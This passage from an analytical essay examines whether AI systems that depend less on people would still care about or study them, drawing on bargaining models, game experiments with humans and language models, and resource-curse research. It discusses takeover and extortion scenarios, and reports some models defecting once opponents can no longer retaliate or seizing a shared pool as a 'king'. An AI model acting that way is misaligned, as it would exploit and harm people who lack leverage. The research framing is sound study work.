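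In Mohseni's wider set of calculations, the care required depends heavily on this premise. When independence, bargaining weight and the harm to humans from a breakdown were all high, the median care required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. It is hard to know which case is more realistic because that depends on what goals future AI systems will have. Mohseni also finds that care for a measurable stand-in for human welfare benefits people less than care for welfare itself, and that competition among AI variants can erode care.

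### Why an uncaring AI might still predict people

If people can harm the AI, it has a reason to deal with them even when it is fully independent. The second part of Theorem 1 adds this threat, γ, to the AI's dependence on people, 1 − θ. An uncaring AI will leave people above their old level only if the share of resources they need to match that level, x<sub>h</sub>, is less than 1 − θ + γ. If the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), people who need 20% of the resources must be able to destroy more than 20% of what the AI could produce. Mohseni doesn't count such a relationship as mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better if people weren't there.

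γ is the fraction of the AI's output that people can destroy, so the same threat gives them less bargaining power as the AI's output grows. Suppose people can destroy 5 units. If the AI can produce 10 units, γ is 0.5 and it would give up as much as half the resources to avoid the damage. If it can produce 100 units, γ is 0.05 and people can extract no more than 5%, which is less than the 20% they need.

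People's threat to interfere may still give the AI a reason to study them after the threat has become too small to secure them a decent share. To adapt the hiring example, suppose the AI needs no human work but would lose 5 units if people interfered, so it offers to pay them to leave it alone. The least they would accept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units, and the AI makes a single offer. If it doesn't know their minimum, its best offer is 2.5, which people accept a quarter of the time, and it saves an average of 0.625 units. If it knows their minimum, it pays exactly that whenever the minimum is below 5, and saves an average of 1.25. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.625 units, whether the AI produces 10 units or 1,000.

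An AI's motive to predict people can outlast its motive to keep them well off. An AI that produces 1,000 units would never give up more than 5 of them (0.5% of its resources) to avoid the damage, but it would use up to 0.625 units to find out what people would settle for.

This motive also weakens eventually if studying people uses resources that become more productive elsewhere. Suppose it takes 0.1% of the AI's resources. The AI then gives up 0.01 units of output if it can produce 10, and 1 unit if it can produce 1,000. Once it can produce more than 625 units, it gives up more than the 0.625 units that the knowledge is worth. Prediction methods that use fewer resources would delay that point. Better defences would bring it closer, because people who can't do much damage aren't worth paying or studying.

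The threat would also influence what the AI learned. It would have reason to learn what provokes people, who could organise resistance and the least it could do to calm them. It would have no reason to learn what would improve their lives unless it expected to offer those improvements in return for their not resisting. It would also have no reason to learn about people too isolated or frightened to cause trouble.

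### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is a well-known economic reason to think that AI could be better than people at everything and still employ them. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that people could keep well-paid jobs as long as something limits the total amount of AI. Computing power is the most likely limit, because AI needs it and people don't.

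Smith, an economics writer, imagines a certain amount of computing that could do either a doctor's work or an engineer's. In an hour-long medical appointment, it produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces only $200. In electrical engineering, it produces $2,000. Using it for the appointment would sacrifice $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor. Smith argues that this holds even if computing gets cheaper, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, which raises the cost of using it for anything else.

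Mohseni accepts that people would add something to production in this situation, so θ would be below 1. But what they add must also be worth more than the share they need. In Smith's example, the computing produces $2,000 alone and the two together produce $2,200. If the whole economy had these proportions, θ would be about 0.91 and an uncaring AI would give up at most 9% of the resources, less than half of what people need when s is 5. If s were 20, they would need only 5%, and exchange could work. We can't tell from the principle of comparative advantage which of these cases to expect.

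The online essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* notes that comparative advantage doesn't prevent a collapse in wages, and another, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, notes that it doesn't ensure enough jobs for everyone who wants one. People still keep horses for entertainment, but they keep far fewer horses than they did before the car.

Smith also worries that people could lose their place in the economy as horses did. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human attention, which became more valuable in other uses. People and AI similarly compete for energy. If more energy were all it took to make more computing, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food. Smith thought this unlikely in 2024, because chip factories are so expensive and hard to build that energy isn't the only bottleneck, and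 because governments would probably step in. When the essay reappeared in 2026, he emphasized the danger more and argued that it was a reason to limit the land and energy that data centres can take.

Smith and Mohseni also make different assumptions about ownership. Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, although he expects this to leave a few owners extremely rich and also worries that AI could own its own means of production. In Mohseni's model, the AI keeps whatever it doesn't give to people. Comparative advantage is more reassuring under Smith's assumption, since people who add little to production could still live on what they own.

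Comparative advantage has a narrower effect on the incentive to learn people's preferences. As long as human doctors are worth hiring, someone has a reason to find out what would attract them. But as the AI's dependence on people falls, the value of knowing the least they would accept falls with the square of that dependence, so small remaining gains from human work would provide very little motive to learn it.

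### Competition among AIs

If several AIs wanted human help, they might have to outbid one another for it. Mohseni analyzes the case where people can work with only one AI at a time. The AIs raise their offers until the winner does no better than the losers. People would then receive the full value of their cooperation, a share of 1 − θ, which is 40% of the resources at θ = 0.6 and 10% at θ = 0.9.

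Competition is a good answer to Theorem 2 because it stops an AI with great bargaining weight from pushing people down to the minimum. It doesn't overcome Theorem 1, because no AI will bid more than human help is worth to it. Competition might also be weaker than you'd expect from the number of AIs, since copies of one model, or models that one company runs, may bargain as a single party.

Competition between AIs for workers would also change what the AIs had reason to learn. An AI that has to offer people the full value of their work gains nothing by knowing the least they would accept. It could still attract them more cheaply by learning which terms they value besides pay, such as safer equipment or fewer night shifts. Competition therefore favours knowledge that benefits people, as long as anyone needs their work.

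### Growth that makes people cheap to satisfy

AI may make the economy so large that keeping people well off would take only a tiny part of it. If the economy became 50 times larger (s = 50), people would need only 2% of the resources to match their old welfare. The AI might still care about losing that 2%.

But an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them has no reason to accept even a small loss for their sake. Mohseni grants that growth reduces the care required. In the formula, if κ rises from 10 to 100 while s rises from 5 to 50, the care required with full AI bargaining weight stays at 0.84. If s stayed at 5, it would rise to 0.98. Growth of this kind keeps the requirement from approaching 1 but doesn't reduce it to zero.

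The objection is strongest against the premise of insatiable goals. It succeeds if people's resource needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources expand. Mohseni doubts this would happen, because people need some food, land and energy however good technology becomes, while an open-ended goal can absorb any amount. That seems right for AIs with open-ended goals, but it isn't a reason to expect AIs to have such goals.

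### Why harm people who don't matter?

Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (December 2024) proposed giving AI systems some legal rights so that they could pursue their goals openly. In the discussion that followed, Barnett argued that as people lose influence, AIs may find it easier to harm them but have less reason to. For example, hunter-gatherers almost never threaten anyone's goals in the modern world, so few people have a reason to act against them. If hunter-gatherers ran the major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason.

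People often kill wild animals without any hostility, by clearing forests and building roads, and powerful AIs might treat people the same way. Barnett gives three reasons to expect AIs to treat people better. People, unlike wild animals, can negotiate, trade and make agreements. AIs may adopt norms against harming weaker agents because newer AIs could one day be stronger than they are. And people might enhance their own abilities enough to keep a place in an economy of AIs.

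Steven Byrnes, who debated the point with Barnett, thought that a group of AIs that didn't care about people could agree to take everything people own. In his view, a negotiated alternative would amount to extortion, and its terms would get worse for people over time because conflict would become less risky for the AIs and people would have less to offer. Barnett replied that AI would create so much new value that even extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. He said people could expect something like a comfortable retirement.

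Under Theorem 2, bargaining can create a great deal of value and still leave people worse off than before if the AI has most of the bargaining weight and people would lose something if bargaining broke down. Mohseni agrees with Barnett about the case in which people would lose nothing. If an AI can get all it wants without touching anything people have, δ is zero and people keep what they had before. So Mohseni and Barnett disagree mostly about whether AIs will want the land, energy and materials that people live on.

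People and companies already compete for resources in a mild form of this way. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data-centre projects are driving up the wages of skilled tradespeople and making homes more expensive to build. This can happen without anyone disliking home buyers. The tradespeople benefit now, but they would stop benefiting if AI no longer needed their labour and kept bidding for land and power.

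Barnett's argument is also weaker if people value things other than consumption. Suppose they value being able to correct the AI, and no amount of wealth would make up for losing that ability. Mohseni shows that an AI with full bargaining weight then needs some care for people even if its goals are limited, because correction might stop it from achieving those goals. If half of human welfare depends on control, and people would use full control to correct a fully successful AI half the time, the AI's care for people, α, must be at least 0.5. If they would correct it a tenth of the time, about 0.17 could be enough. More effective oversight therefore requires an AI that is more willing to accept it.

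An AI that has no reason to harm people may also have no reason to learn about them. People who clear a forest seldom find out first what the animals in it need, and that lack of interest causes much of the damage. Even if Barnett is right that powerless people would be safe from deliberate attack, an AI could still harm them by making decisions without working out how they would be affected.

### What AI needs people for in 2026

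By the standards of the model, AI still depends almost completely on people. In a published debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep increasing their numbers if every human died. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes about AI and robotics. To survive without people, AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, maintain power plants and repair whatever broke. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, though nobody has mapped the work in enough detail to know.

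Building data centres alone requires a lot of scarce labour. A manager of Google's data-centre operations in Ohio and Indiana wrote that hundreds of thousands of skilled trade jobs were open across the United States, including for master electricians and lead pipefitters. *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) reports that 2.1 million such jobs could go unfilled by 2030. Many of these jobs are unrelated to AI, but data centres must compete for the same workers.

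Chip factories are short of people too. They can't operate at scale without a steady supply of workers who have specialised skills and can work in cleanrooms, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University. *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays as labor shortage nears 157,000* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the US shortage could approach 157,000 workers by 2030, which might delay new plants and limit the supply of chips. The head of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, said in June 2026 that talent was what the company lacked most (AsiaOne, *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan*, 2026).

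Some of what these workers know has never been written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. A machine may need particular settings that only a few people in Taiwan know. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects more capable AIs to work out the rest by trial and error.

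This dependence gives companies a reason to find out what their workers want. Lee mentions that chip factories need people to repair machines at night, and that Taiwanese workers may be more willing than Americans to work that shift. A company that wants to build a factory in Arizona has to know whether this is true and what would persuade American workers to take the shift.

Research may stop needing people sooner than physical work does. According to a summary of the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any remote computer task by the early 2030s. Such systems could at first rely on human labour to build robots, but Cotra thinks that within another one or two years they could run chip factories, gather raw materials and do repairs without people.

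Lee is much more doubtful about the physical work. In the debate, Cotra puts the chance of fully self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Lee puts it at less than 10% within twenty years. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee points to their hands, their batteries and the cost of repairing them. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. This could still require a great many people, because each has to be in the right place, such as a particular mine in Chile.

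These forecasts matter more for the incentive to understand people than forecasts of how capable AI will become. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people. But θ treats humanity as one party, and even tens of millions of people are at most about 1% of the world's population. AI could depend completely on its electricians and chip engineers while needing nothing from most other people. Mohseni also shows that even the workers AI needs have little leverage if it can easily replace one group with another.

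Lee thinks that AI could stop needing people's skills a decade or longer before it stops needing their bodies. During that time, an AI might use cameras and earpieces to tell untrained workers exactly what to do. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with this, and the AI would need to know whether they would. Cotra warns that if the number of people the AI needed then fell to thousands or hundreds, a few who were willing to help or whom it could coerce might be enough for a takeover. Such an AI would have a strong reason to understand those few people extremely well, but much less reason to understand anyone else.

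## How do people and language models behave when the other side loses its veto?

As a purely self-interested AI came to need people less, it would offer them less and lose interest in what they wanted. But people seldom act from pure self-interest, and language models learn from what people write, so we can't assume that either will behave this way. Economists study how people behave using two games that differ in whether the weaker side can refuse. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a receiver accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the receiver has to take whatever the proposer leaves her.

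### What people offer with and without a veto

In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can veto the split, people offer about 40% of the money on average. In the dictator game, where there is no veto, they give about 28%, or roughly 70% as much. The ultimatum game average comes from 37 studies, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses it as a human benchmark. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with the dictator game average, which comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel.

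This comparison is crude because the two averages come from different experiments. Forsythe and colleagues ran both games side by side in 1994. Proposers playing for real money gave less when the receiver couldn't refuse, and the researchers concluded that a taste for fairness could not fully explain ultimatum offers.

Some of the 28% that remains may come from wanting to do what others think proper, rather than from care for the receiver. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) analyses ratings in which people judged giving nothing in a dictator game much more harshly than giving five units, although the receiver could not retaliate.

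Giving in dictator games is also weak evidence about how people model others' preferences. Everyone wants money, so a dictator can be generous without learning anything about the receiver. But an employer who wanted to be kind to technicians would have to know whether they preferred safer tools or fewer night shifts.

In a case between a full veto and none, the receiver can refuse but has little to fall back on. In *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2017) varied what each side would get if they failed to agree. Proposers and receivers both demanded more as their own outside option improved, and equal splits became less common. Refusals became more likely when the two outside options were very unequal. The stronger side may have misjudged what the weaker side would accept, or worried less about a breakdown because it had more to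 fall back on. People seemed to follow a principle of fairness, but they applied it inconsistently and in their own favour.

### Buying information and turning it down

A proposer who wants to avoid a refusal benefits from knowing what the receiver will accept. In *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency*, Gehrig, Güth and Levínský let proposers buy information about outside options that they didn't know in advance. Proposers bought too much of this information in every version of the experiment. It was worth more when receivers could see whether the proposer had bought it, because receivers then accepted more offers. A proposer may therefore gain from being seen to seek information, as well as from the information itself.

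Poulsen and Tan (2006), in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, found nearly the opposite with a different kind of free information. Before making an offer, proposers could learn the lowest amount the receiver would accept, but a substantial proportion declined.

Proposers had a reason to be wary of looking at the receiver's minimum. A receiver who expects the proposer to look can set a very high minimum, say 90 out of 100. A proposer who sees it does better by offering 90 than by getting nothing, so in theory the receiver gets most of the money when the information is free. In practice, the free information hurt proposers only a little. Some stayed uninformed, and most of those who looked refused to offer more than half.

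So people's interest in information doesn't closely match its predicted value. But as Poulsen and Tan's experiment went on, more proposers looked at the information, and more used it to earn as much as possible. People moved towards the self-interested prediction with practice, and an AI trained on millions of negotiations might move further.

All these receivers could refuse an offer. Without that veto, a selfish proposer has no use for knowing the lowest offer the receiver would accept, and the only thing left to learn about the receiver is how the proposer's choice will affect her.

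### Choosing not to know

Many people prefer not to learn even whether their choice would harm someone else. In a typical experiment on wilful ignorance, someone chooses between two options, one of which pays them slightly more. That option might be bad for another person, and the chooser can easily find out before deciding.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. About 40% chose not to learn the consequences of their decisions. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters told people the consequences. If those who chose to learn them behaved as they would have if told, the other 40% account for the whole difference, and their rate of altruistic choices was about 39 points lower than if they had known.

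Vu and colleagues think self-image explains part of this, and their evidence is consistent with people looking for an excuse. People can take an extra dollar and still feel decent if they don't know it comes at someone else's expense, whereas taking it knowingly would mean admitting they are selfish.

An AI probably wouldn't have this motive. A purely selfish AI would take the better-paid option whatever it did to the other person, so it would need no excuse and finding out the consequences would be a waste of effort. An AI that cared about people and had no self-image to protect would find out, because knowing the consequences could only help it choose. The human kind of wilful ignorance occurs between these two cases, among people who would behave better if they knew the consequences but would rather not have to.

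An AI could also end up avoiding such knowledge in other ways. If its developers penalise it for knowingly harming people but not for failing to check, it may learn in training not to check. A company that relies on the AI may also find harm easier to defend if the company didn't know about it. The meta-analysis covers individual people making choices for themselves, so we can't use it to estimate how likely either of these is.

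### Does power make people worse at seeing other points of view?

In 1993 the psychologist Susan Fiske argued that people pay close attention to those who control what happens to them. Subordinates study their bosses, while bosses have less need to study their subordinates and can rely on stereotypes. Her theory resembles the economic argument that knowledge of others loses value as one depends on them less, but it concerns how people allocate limited attention.

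Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that power also makes people worse at taking another's perspective. According to Kellogg Insight's *Losing Touch* (2009), they asked some participants to recall a time when they had a lot of power and others a time when they had little. Everyone then drew a letter E on their own forehead. Those who had recalled having power were three times as likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them.

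In another experiment, participants who had recalled having power were more likely to think that a reader would detect sarcasm in an email, even though the reader lacked the background needed to notice it. In a third, they made more mistakes than a comparison group when identifying the emotions in 24 photographs of faces.

These findings have not replicated well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, part of an online catalogue of replications, lists only one replication, from a large project called Many Labs 3, and it failed. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the letter experiment in person and ran variants online with American and British participants. Only the online American group leaned in the predicted direction.

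Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. The interval excludes a threefold difference like the original one, which would give an odds ratio of 3 or more, or a third or less if the comparison is reversed.

Even if the finding had replicated, it would have shown little about bargaining, because remembering a time when you had power doesn't make you depend less on anyone now, and nobody in the letter experiment lost anything by ignoring the observer. The failed replications count against the idea that feeling powerful is enough to make people worse at understanding what others think. Fiske's claim about dependence could still be right, and field experiments on officials who need some citizens more than others come closer to testing it.

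### What language models give when nobody can refuse

Language models give generously in the dictator game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had eight models play the game 100 times each and compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering.

| Developer and models | Share given by the ordinary model | Share given by the reasoning version |
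|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% |

Seven of the eight models gave more than the human average of 28%, and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost exactly that. Reasoning reduced giving in every model family. GPT-4o divided the money equally in 99% of its games, while o1 gave nothing in 16% of its games.

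An equal split is hard to interpret because a model might choose it out of regard for the receiver's welfare, or because most of the writing it learned from recommends equal splits. The money also isn't real, so the model loses nothing by being generous.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a prompt can easily change such generosity. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave 46.4% under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told to act as a "generous" person, and 22.1% when that one word was changed to "selfish".

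They then located patterns of activity inside the model that differed between the generous and selfish versions, and strengthened or weakened them directly. Even with the neutral prompt, this raised giving towards an equal split or lowered it towards zero. The same adjustment worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor sends money hoping the other player will return some, the model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the generous adjustment and fell to 2.8% with the selfish one. The person who writes the prompt or trains the model can influence how much it gives, but the receiver in a dictator game cannot.

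Although reasoning models gave less, other results don't show a steady trend toward less generosity in more capable models. Affonso tested 25 models on games in which each player gains by being selfish, though all do better if they all cooperate. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Flash models. In Li and Shirado's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 two-player games of this kind, even with extended thinking.

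Anthropic's models offered 40–50% in Affonso's ultimatum games, where the other side had a veto, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 41% or 32% in Li and Shirado's dictator games, where it did not. These results would fit a modest fall in offers without the veto, but the models and prompts were different. Having the same model play both games under the same instructions would give a better estimate of the veto's effect.

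### When the other side can no longer punish

Affonso's repeated games show how a model behaves when it no longer has to worry about retaliation. Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. A player who behaved selfishly risked punishment in the next round, except in the tenth, when no rounds remained. People typically cooperate only 10–20% of the time in such a final round.

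Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed almost level, at 56% and then 57%, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61% to 32%. Judged by round nine alone, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 would have seemed about equally cooperative. Similarly, if a powerful AI treats people well while they can retaliate, we still don't know how it would treat them once they couldn't.

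Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that they may not have worked out that the last round was different. Their cooperation also depended heavily on what the opponent had done. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had not. This looks more like reciprocity than concern for the opponent's welfare. Reciprocity would protect people who could no longer punish the AI, as long as the AI thought they had treated it well. The estimates for the leading models are imprecise because each played each fixed opponent only once per game.

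Borah (2026) made the imbalance of power permanent in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four copies of one model shared a pool of $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, every copy could take up to $30. If less than $12 was left, the pool collapsed. Otherwise, the remainder doubled, up to the original $120. In another version, one copy became a "king" that moved last and could take everything that remained.

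Of the six models with detailed results, five kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run when the players were equal. With a king, only GPT-4o did so in every run. OpenAI's o3 did so in two of five runs, and the other four models never did. GPT-5's pool never survived under a king. It always survived under a "boss" who also moved last but could take no more than $30, so moving last was not the main problem for GPT-5.

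These kings acted selfishly but still earned less than the average member of a group of equals. Groups of four GPT-5 players earned an average total of 185 with a king and 925 as equals, or about 231 per player. Even a king who kept all 185 would therefore have done better as an equal. This was true of all four models whose pools never lasted. In the successful runs by GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, much as Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating when its opponent could no longer respond.

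### How models respond to outside options

People demand more when they have more to fall back on. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found no such pattern in four small OpenAI models. The models negotiated the price of a house that the buyer valued at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000, so any price in between suited both. Across six versions, the researchers varied each side's outside option and how urgently it needed a deal.

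GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions when the prompt included details of the house. With the same details, o4-mini settled at $235,000, the worst possible price for the buyer, when the buyer was strong, and at about $226,000 when the seller was strong. Models that respond this erratically to their own bargaining position probably didn't adjust how closely they studied the other side. But these are old, small models, and current ones may well do better.

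Some newer results suggest that inequality does affect models, though not gradually. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents made choices that jointly set a price, and the experimenters varied how differently the two valued the outcome. When the gap was small, the agents behaved alike and avoided the choice that would have benefited them most immediately. When it was large, they essentially pursued their own immediate gain, and the switch between the two behaviors was sudden. If models respond to power in the same way, tests with small imbalances could miss the effect.

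How much a model gets from a negotiation may depend as much on its developer as on its capability. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models created larger gains, but how those gains were divided varied markedly between developers. A model's bargaining power therefore may not rise in step with its capability.

People may use their veto differently when the proposer is an AI. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain over 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. People offered less to the AI. They were also more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI if its earnings might go to another participant than if the earnings went to nobody. Many commercial AI negotiators act for a person or a firm. If customers hesitate to refuse such an agent's offers, the agent has less need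 to find out what they consider fair.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures whether a model pays more or less attention to what others want as its power changes, and no published experiment seems to do so. There also seems to be no published experiment in which a model chooses whether to learn the other side's payoffs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, chose which side would know the other's limit, rather than leaving that to the models. Borah measured what the powerful agent took, which could change even if what the agent knew or tried to find out stayed the same.

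Such an experiment would not be hard to build. A model would divide 100 units with a receiver without knowing the receiver's minimum acceptable offer, but it could pay a small fee to learn it. The experimenters would vary q, the chance that a refusal takes effect. If a refusal didn't take effect, the receiver would have to accept the model's offer. The game is the ultimatum game when q = 1 and the dictator game when q = 0.

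Suppose the minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the model cares only about its own share. A model that has paid to learn the minimum offers exactly that amount if it is below 100q. Otherwise it offers nothing, and keeps everything if the refusal fails. A model that hasn't paid offers 100 − 50/q when q is above one half, and nothing when q is lower. The predictions below come from this calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result.

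| Chance that a refusal takes effect | Best offer without knowing the minimum | Value of knowing the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 25 |
| 75% | 33 | 19.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 2 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A selfish model should stop making blind offers while the receiver still has half a veto, but should keep paying for information well after that. If a model still gave about 28% once the receiver had no veto, but had stopped buying information, it would be as generous as a typical human dictator but have no interest in the receiver.

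Money is too simple to test whether a model estimates what the receiver values, because receivers predictably want more of it. A better test would use goods that people value differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, gave three players coloured chips and told each player privately what each colour was worth to them. They ran the game with 216 people, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a program that estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted or refused. Groups played by the program achieved 74–80% of the greatest possible total gain. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% and human groups 59%. All the players had equal power, but a new version could easily let some players impose trades on others.

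The experimenters could then separately measure knowledge by asking the model to predict which bundles the receiver would choose, responsiveness by changing only her values and seeing whether its offers followed, and care by checking whether it still paid to learn those values when she couldn't refuse. The model's questions would also matter, because a selfish model would ask what is the least she would accept, while a caring one would ask what would do her the most good.

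A model might also buy information out of habit, so some trials should offer it facts that are useless to everyone. Because models are trained on a lot of text about ultimatum and dictator games, the task should look like ordinary work, such as drawing up a rota for technicians who can resign in some versions but not others.

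## Do governments that need their citizens less learn less about them?

Governments differ a great deal in how much they need their citizens. Some depend on taxes, which fall when farms and firms do badly, while others depend on oil, which a small workforce can pump. Political scientists have compared the two kinds for decades, but they have much more evidence about how these governments act than about what they try to find out.

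### Why a dictator might allow a free press

The closest political counterpart to the hiring model is a theory of press freedom under dictatorship. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2007), in *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, asked how a dictator can get his officials to do their jobs. They published a later version in 2009 as *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*. Because the dictator can't see how hard his officials work, he doesn't know whether the governor of a province that does badly was lazy or unlucky, so threatening to dismiss lazy governors does little to motivate them.

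A dictator could have his secret police, who report only to him, monitor his officials. But a governor who fears for his job can bribe the agents with a share of what he steals. It is harder to buy off a large number of independent journalists. Citizens read the newspapers too, though, and when they learn that the government is failing, they also learn that everyone else knows it, which makes it easier to rise up together. In deciding whether to allow a free press, the dictator has to weigh better officials against a greater risk of revolt.

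An invented example shows how oil can change whether a dictator censors the press. Suppose taxes bring in 40 units a year under censorship and 60 with a free press, because officials then work harder. A free press also creates a 10% chance that the dictator loses everything. Without oil, he can expect 54 units with a free press (90% of 60) and 40 without one, so he allows it. If oil adds 200 units, he can expect 234 with a free press (90% of 260) and 240 without one, so he censors it. He is better off censoring it whenever oil adds more than 140 units.

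In this example, knowing which officials are lazy is worth 20 units in extra taxes whether or not the dictator has oil. When he has oil, he gives up that knowledge because he has more to lose by getting it. In the hiring model, by contrast, the AI had less reason to learn because the knowledge became less valuable. Both can happen to a dictator, and Egorov and colleagues argue that oil income also makes good government matter less to him.

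They tested the theory on panel data, which follow many countries over several years. Comparing each country with its own past removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as geography or colonial history. Oil reserves 10% larger were associated with media freedom about 0.3 points lower on a 100-point scale. At that rate, doubling a country's reserves would be associated with a modest fall of about 2 points. They found no relationship in mature democracies, as one would expect where a leader cannot close newspapers at will.

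The panel is better evidence for the prediction than for the motive behind it. An oil-rich ruler can more easily afford to buy up newspapers and may have more corruption to hide. Either would make the press less free even if he wanted information as much as ever.

The theory also concerns information about how well officials perform, which only partly shows what citizens want. A dictator who reads that a governor stole the flood relief can infer that people wanted the relief, but not whether they would rather have had a dyke or a clinic. A newspaper that can expose governors will usually print other complaints too, so a dictator who closes it loses both kinds of knowledge, but he could in principle keep the first kind without the second.

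AI might let a ruler judge his officials without a free press. In this theory, the secret police fail at this because agents and officials collude, but an automated system that watched officials and answered only to the ruler might not collude. He could then judge his officials without letting citizens learn anything from one another, and a free press would lose its main use to him even in a country with no oil. This is a conjecture, but it follows directly from the theory. If it is right, a ruler could stay informed without letting his people speak freely.

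### Does oil make governments answer less to their people?

The theory is part of a much larger dispute over the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals harm the countries that have them. In its political version, a government funded by oil answers less to its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more heavily on oil exports were less democratic, outside the Middle East as well as within it.

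Ross considered three explanations and found at least limited support for each. The first, called the rentier effect, is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which gives people less reason to demand a say. The second is that oil money pays for police and soldiers to put down opposition. The third is that growth from oil may not bring the social and cultural changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy. Only the rentier effect is mainly about needing citizens less. Stronger police reduce the harm people can do to a government, which is a different source of bargaining power.

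Comparing oil states with other countries can easily mislead. An oil state may have been autocratic long before it produced oil, and a badly governed country may rely on oil because few other industries succeed there. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and followed each country over time. They found that countries did not systematically become less democratic as they came to rely on oil and minerals. If they are right, oil has little to do with why oil states answer less to their people.

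Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reexamined the same data and models and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. During the 1970s, governments in developing countries took control of oil profits that foreign companies had been collecting. This seems a plausible reason for the change, since oil makes a government less dependent on its citizens only if the government gets the money.

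According to a review by Ross (2013), *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This is a narrower claim than that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. Ross is a party to the dispute, so his review is not independent.

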